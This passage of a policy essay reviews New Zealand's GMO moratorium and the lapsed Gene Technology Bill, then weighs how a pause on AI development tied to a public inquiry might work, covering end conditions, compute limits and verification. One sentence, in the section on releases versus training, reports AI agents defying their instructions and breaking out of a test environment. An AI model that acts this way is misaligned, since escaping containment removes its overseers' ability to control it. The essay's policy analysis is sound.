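The law lasted better than the work done during the moratorium. The 2008 review by McGuinness, White and Versteeg of the Royal Commission's 49 recommendations found that the government had carried out a substantial share of them only partly or not at all, including some it had accepted.

The Bioethics Council was one of the clearer successes. Baal recalls that it held public discussions and wrote guidance for policymakers on subjects from nanotechnology to the transfer of genes between people and animals. It did not rule on individual applications. The government abolished it in 2009, and she argues that officials have since mostly treated decisions about new organisms as technical ones.

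In the government's 2001 response, ministers had suggested that the future council could consider several awkward recommendations, such as the one on finding alternatives to human genes in animals. When the council closed, it was no longer clear who should consider them. In March 2025 the science minister, Shane Reti, told a select committee that environmental ethics was "not part of my current thinking".

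### The Gene Technology Bill

In late 2024, the National, ACT and New Zealand First coalition introduced a bill to replace this regime for GMOs. According to RNZ's *Select Committee hears submissions on Gene Technology Bill* (2025), the bill drew on Australia's Gene Technology Act and would create a new system led by the EPA. Ministers planned to pass it by the end of 2025.

Judith Collins, then the responsible minister, said the bill would end a "near 30-year ban on gene technology outside the lab", in a statement that Scoop published as *Gene Technology Bill Passes First Reading*. Others repeated the phrase. RNZ's *Gene technology bill delayed again; PM says 'it's complicated'* (2025) referred to a "30-year ban", and Steele to an "effective" ban.

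There was no such ban. The HSNO Act of 1996 requires approval for work with GMOs and for their release, but it has allowed outdoor field tests throughout, and the regulator has approved releases under it. The only general prohibition on release applications was the statutory moratorium, which lasted about 17 months. "Effective ban" is a fair way to put Rolleston's complaint about cost, but that complaint is about how the law works in practice, not what it prohibits.

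The public response resembled the one in 2001. Parliament's Health Committee received about 15,000 submissions, most of them opposed. The campaign group GE Free NZ counted 14,321 against out of 14,745, or 97%, in *Failures in Gene Technology Bill Process Leaves NZ’s Health and Environment* (2025), compared with the Royal Commission's figure of 92%. As in 2001, the submitters had chosen to write in. GE Free NZ also presented a petition with 6,058 signatures asking Parliament to halt the bill and hold a new commission of inquiry.

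The committee reported on 10 October 2025, after two extensions, and recommended that the bill go ahead with changes. RNZ's *NZ First to withhold support for Gene Tech bill unless major changes* (2025) lists the changes that all parties supported. Under these changes, the regulator would answer to the EPA instead of the minister, and the minister could not intervene in individual decisions. A quarter of a century earlier, the Royal Commission had wanted a politician to decide on the first crop.

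The parties agreed on little else. New Zealand First called the bill "far too liberal" and refused to vote for it without major changes, although its own coalition agreement included liberalising these laws. ACT supported the liberalisation but objected to a proposed Māori advisory committee, while the Greens complained that the committee would have too little power. Labour said the bill combined widely supported uses, such as medical research and industrial fermentation, with much riskier outdoor uses. Respondents to the Commission's telephone survey had made a similar distinction, with majority approval for medical uses but not for GM food.

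All sides accepted that the existing law needed updating. But McGregor points out in *Divided over DNA* that once New Zealand First sided with the opposition parties, a majority of MPs thought this bill went too far. Labour had been able to replace a partner that objected to releases after the 2002 election, but National could not do so in 2025.

Ministers were still negotiating in May 2026, and National had approached Labour for support. Baal reported that the second reading was due in the week of 22 July, but New Zealand Parliament's *Gene Technology Bill* (2026) still showed it as pending in August. Parliament last sat on 23 September. NEWS WIRE's *Nine sitting days left and about 100 bills still waiting in Parliament* (2026) reported that all unfinished bills would lapse when Parliament dissolved on 1 October. The gene technology bill almost certainly lapsed, since NEWS WIRE's *Parliament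 rises for the 2026 election with 60 bills unfinished* (2026) does not name it among the bills passed in the final week.

The new Parliament could revive the lapsed bill by resolution at the stage it had reached. During the campaign, the Green Party's *Greens say all its enviro policies are on the table* (2026) listed the bill among the measures that a re-elected coalition would pass or advance. There was no sign of a revival by early December.

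The three coalition parties won 65 of 130 seats in the election of 7 November, one short of a majority (MacManus, *The final 2026 election results are in, but who actually won?*, 2026). Prime Minister Christopher Luxon therefore needs the centrist Opportunity Party's support to stay in office (Reuters, *New Zealand’s ruling coalition falls short of majority in election final count*, 2026). Talks had begun by the end of November, but Oliver, in *Kingmaker or spoiler?* (2026), thought a government was unlikely to form before the new year.

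Even with Opportunity's seven seats, National and ACT would have only 60 votes, six short of the majority needed to pass the bill over New Zealand First's objections. A new government that wants to change the law will have to satisfy New Zealand First or win opposition votes, most plausibly from Labour. Until the law changes, anyone who wants to release a GM crop must pass the 2003 tests.

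## Which parts could carry over to an AI pause tied to a public inquiry

No published proposal for an AI pause seems to cite the New Zealand moratorium, so this comparison is original. People looking for precedents mostly turn to treaties. In Tribe's *Should we put the brakes on AI?* (2026), Andrew Lensen, an AI lecturer in Wellington, called the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer a success and the Paris Agreement on climate change a disappointment. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) compares AI campaigns with the voluntary moratorium that biologists called for in 1974 on some gene-splicing research. In 1975, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California to write the guidelines for lifting it.

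Blue and Hogan criticize the Asilomar model for letting the people who build a technology define the debate about it. That criticism applies less to New Zealand, where researchers also held back voluntarily but independent commissioners heard the evidence and elected ministers made the decision.

Two recent initiatives each use half of this design. South Australia's Royal Commission into Artificial Intelligence started work in October 2026 with no accompanying pause. The state government said it would not delay any state AI rules for the commission, according to Information Age's *South Australia names AI Royal Commission panel* (2026). New Zealand's Greens want a moratorium on consents for new data centres, without an inquiry. The Spinoff's *If AI is about to upend everything, where's all the AI policy?* quotes their co-leader, Chlöe Swarbrick, describing the moratorium as "breathing room"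 in which to write regulations.

### How current proposals would end a pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop voluntarily. New Zealand's ministers had made a similar threat in 2000 but, unlike the signatories, they could carry it out. No major laboratory paused after the letter. Duncan (2023), in *Will AI control our politics, or vice versa?*, thought the letter unrealistic about what governments could achieve in six months. New Zealand's experience supports his view, since its 2002 act alone took nearly seven months to pass.

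By October 2025 the campaigners had dropped the time limit. In a statement published by the Future of Life Institute, they called for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at all intellectual tasks. The prohibition would stay in place until there was "broad scientific consensus" that development would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in".

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted a treaty to put such a prohibition into practice. They suggest ending it only after researchers in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, have built a years-long record of success, and also requiring strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored development project. They think the halt could last for decades.

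In June 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, warned in *When AI builds itself* that AI systems might become able to design their own successors, and argued that the world should have the option of pausing. The company wrote that a pause would be credible only with rules for starting and ending it and someone to rule on disputes, but it did not propose any.

In *Anthropic's call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions*, Hahn asked, "a pause toward what, exactly?" He wanted to know how well researchers would have to understand the inner workings of AI systems before development resumed, and who would check. Hahn slightly overstated his case by describing Anthropic's document as a call for a worldwide pause. Anthropic wanted to develop the means of carrying one out, and expected to take part if other leading developers verifiably did the same. But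 his criticism holds, because nobody can design a process for ending a pause without knowing what it has to check.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), has since argued for a milder measure, slowing gains in capability so that work on preventing risks can keep up. On 30 November he described stopping or pausing as "both infeasible and undesirable" (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, would rather pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American development would resume as slowly as it could without losing the race. Of these proposals, Lifland's is the closest to New Zealand's voluntary moratorium, since it ties the pause to a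 process that will finish whatever its outcome.

### A date or a condition

New Zealand's moratorium had a fixed end date, which left no room for argument about when it would end, but the date did not depend on progress. The moratorium expired in October 2003 even though the rules for growing GM and GM-free crops side by side were unfinished and most people polled wanted an extension.

If Parliament had instead used the conditions in the 2025 superintelligence statement, ministers could hardly have claimed strong public support, and the ban would have continued. A condition that the coexistence rules be finished might also have gone unmet, because researchers could not study commercial GM crops while the law kept those crops out of the fields. Alignment researchers would face a similar problem under the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues. They would have to build their record on systems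 weaker than the ones they were worried about, because the treaty would forbid anyone to build stronger ones.

If a pause ends on a fixed date, the technology can be released even if the work is unfinished. Ending the pause only when a condition is met prevents this, but it gives those who lose money by waiting a reason to attack the condition or whoever judges it. The better choice depends on the harm. New Zealand risked contaminated crops and lost export markets, but some people fear that superintelligence could cause human extinction, and they have good reason to reject an automatic end. However, an open-ended pause is harder to get, and New Zealand's industry had told officials that it feared one.

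A legislature could set a pause to run to a fixed date, by which an independent body would report on a list of conditions and legislators would have to vote. The important choice is what happens if they fail to vote. In New Zealand, the pause ended by default. Where the possible harm is irreversible, a missed vote should probably extend the pause for a short, limited period.

Who judges whether the conditions have been met matters as much as the conditions themselves. In 2025, OpenAI and Meta promised to stop development if their systems reached "critical" levels of risk without adequate safeguards. US senator Bernie Sanders cited these promises in a letter to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and told them that AI had now reached such a threshold. The companies have continued development, and under these promises each company decides for itself whether it has reached its threshold.

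### Release or training

New Zealand stopped releases but let laboratory research continue. The direct counterpart for AI would be to ban the deployment of new models but let companies keep training and testing them internally. This could reduce harms that depend on wide public use, such as fraud or sudden job losses. The ban would be most valuable for models whose developers intend to publish the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because nobody can recall the weights once people have copied them.

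A model that runs only on its developer's computers is easier to withdraw than a GMO. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models, and that the company did so by switching them off for everyone.

A ban on deployment would do little about dangers that arise inside a laboratory. New Zealand could let research continue because officials trusted containment and knew of no escapes. AI developers have a worse record. *What could NZ do better as the clouds of AI apocalypse circle* (Manhire, 2026) describes how AI agents defied their instructions and broke out of a test environment in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. An unreleased model can also help build a more capable one. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of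 the code that Anthropic added to its codebase.

Scher and colleagues therefore propose the reverse of the New Zealand arrangement. People could keep using existing AI, but developers could not train a new model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Training DeepSeek-R1, a well-known Chinese model, took about four times the upper limit. Governments would also restrict research into better training methods. Without that restriction, developers would need about a third as much computation each year as the year before to reach the same capability, so the limits would soon do little to prevent more capable models.

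A training pause would cost AI companies far more than the moratorium cost New Zealand's researchers. The moratorium's exemptions could not carry over, because New Zealand let researchers apply for a field test if waiting would reduce the value of a substantial investment, and almost every large training run would meet that condition.

### Licences, rivals and verification

The voluntary moratorium worked largely because the law already required a licence. An AI developer generally needs no permit to start training a model, so a government would have to create a licensing system before it could suspend one. The Greens' proposed data-centre moratorium avoids this problem by using consents that builders already need, though it would not affect models trained abroad.

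An AI pause would affect few developers, just as New Zealand's moratorium affected few applicants. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most capable AI systems, and training those systems takes thousands of specialised chips. But the Life Sciences Network could largely speak for the industry in New Zealand, while no single body could speak for all AI developers. Waiting would also cost AI developers much more. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that, days before Anthropic published its document on pausing, the company had reportedly filed for a stock market listing at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. By contrast, officials in New Zealand knew of nobody with a GMO ready to release.

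Rivalry between countries makes the biggest difference. New Zealand could pause alone and still get most of the benefit, because a GM crop in a Canadian field does not spread pollen in Canterbury. Border controls mostly kept GM crops out, though the contaminated corn seed showed that they were not perfect. A dangerous AI system could do harm anywhere, including in a country that had paused. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. President Trump, who dismissed the warnings about AI as a "hoax", similarly argued that stronger regulation would help China.

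*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which learn from American models and could steal American methods. That is plausible, so one country might be able to pause for longer than its lead suggests before others catch up. But the others would keep making progress, so a long pause would still need an international agreement.

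Each side would then have to check that the other had stopped. Anthropic warned that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that a developer who carried on secretly could take the lead. Scher and colleagues propose that inspectors locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory and monitor their use. Under their plan, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 top-end Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

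Muhammad Amir, writing for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, doubts that anything like this would work, because AI depends on data, algorithms and talent spread across the world economy. He points out that China made advanced chips despite American export controls. That does not show that China could hide the huge data centres needed for the largest training runs, so the inspection plan looks technically possible for now. Whether either government would let the other's inspectors in is a harder question, and New Zealand's experience does not help to answer it.

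### Running an inquiry when the evidence ages fast

The public inquiry is the easiest part to copy, and a country can hold one without its rivals' agreement. But New Zealand's took about 14 months, and AI can change a great deal in that time.

CORE-Bench tests whether an AI model can reproduce the results of a published paper from its code and data. According to Anthropic, AI systems succeeded roughly 20% of the time in 2024 and scored close to the maximum fifteen months later. A commission that started work in 2024 and sat for about as long as New Zealand's would have heard early evidence that AI usually failed at this task, and that evidence would no longer have been true around the time the commission reported.

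The delay between the last hearing and the report would matter too. Anthropic found that the length of tasks AI models can reliably complete was doubling about every four months. At that rate, task length would grow about elevenfold in 14 months, and would double in the four months between the close of New Zealand's formal hearings and the Commission's report.

South Australia has given its commissioners nine months, and their terms of reference include considering practical action in the short to medium term, according to The Queenslander's *Former judge selected as nation-first AI probe boots up* (2026). In its *South Australian AI Strategy Submission* (2026), the technology industry group AIIA had asked for the state's AI strategy to include reviews at least once a year, interim updates and a standing advisory body. The proposal is sensible, but at the rate Anthropic reported, the length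 of tasks AI can complete would grow eightfold between annual reviews. A standing body would need its own testers and the power to report whenever results changed.

Frequent advice also gives politicians more chances to interfere. The Queenslander's *'Political' concerns after AI inquiry's letter vetted* (2026) reported that an Australian senator voiced concern in October 2026 after critics accused the government of vetting a letter of recommendations from an independent AI inquiry. Publishing every interim report automatically would reduce that risk. A standing body also needs some protection from abolition. New Zealand's Bioethics Council lasted only until 2009.

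The commissioners in New Zealand partly avoided the problem of evidence going out of date by leaving the regulator to assess individual risks. An AI inquiry could likewise recommend which tests a developer must pass and who should run them, instead of trying to settle what AI can do.

A real pause on training would also slow improvement in the most capable systems, so an inquiry's evidence would stay current for longer, although people would still find new uses for existing models. A pause on deployment alone would leave the inquiry with outdated evidence, because companies would keep improving their internal models while outsiders could examine only the old ones. The commissioners would need the power to inspect unreleased systems, and a commission in Adelaide or Wellington probably could not force a Californian company to allow this.

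Commissioners with both expertise and distance from the industry would also be hard to find. None of New Zealand's four had a record of involvement in the GM debate. South Australia chose a former judge as chair, but the other commissioners are Christopher Manning, an AI researcher who is also a partner in a venture capital firm, and Kate Pounder, a former head of a technology industry body who has worked with OpenAI. Manning and Pounder should understand the evidence quickly, but critics of the industry may dismiss their conclusions more easily.

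### What supporters and sceptics can claim

Supporters of an AI pause can point to New Zealand's moratorium, which held and ended on time with a new law in place. Ministers secured it by negotiating an expansion of industry's limited offer, and AI companies have now made partial offers too. OpenAI called for an international organisation that could slow development when needed, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. A determined government could treat these statements as a starting point for negotiations.

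Sceptics can answer that New Zealand had nearly everything in its favour: a regulator, a small industry, no finished products and no need for a rival's cooperation. They can add that a promise is easy to keep when nobody wants to break it, whereas AI companies want to train their next models now. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that none of these companies could risk stopping alone.

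The sceptics have the better argument about pausing AI development, at least for training. The supporters have a stronger case for holding an inquiry and for agreeing in advance on an end to the pause, because neither depended on New Zealand's favourable conditions.

An inquiry may also go against the pause's supporters. The Greens campaigned for the Royal Commission, which then rejected the GM-free country that most submitters wanted. An AI inquiry might likewise recommend going ahead with safeguards, and ministers might then drop some of them. South Australia's commissioners already have instructions to look for ways to make local industry more competitive.

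The Greens had the most influence before the inquiry was set up, when Labour needed their votes, but they gained no control over what would happen after it. By the time they tried to stop the moratorium from expiring, Labour could govern without them. Campaigners for an AI pause would do better to settle its exit terms before the inquiry opens, while politicians still need their support.
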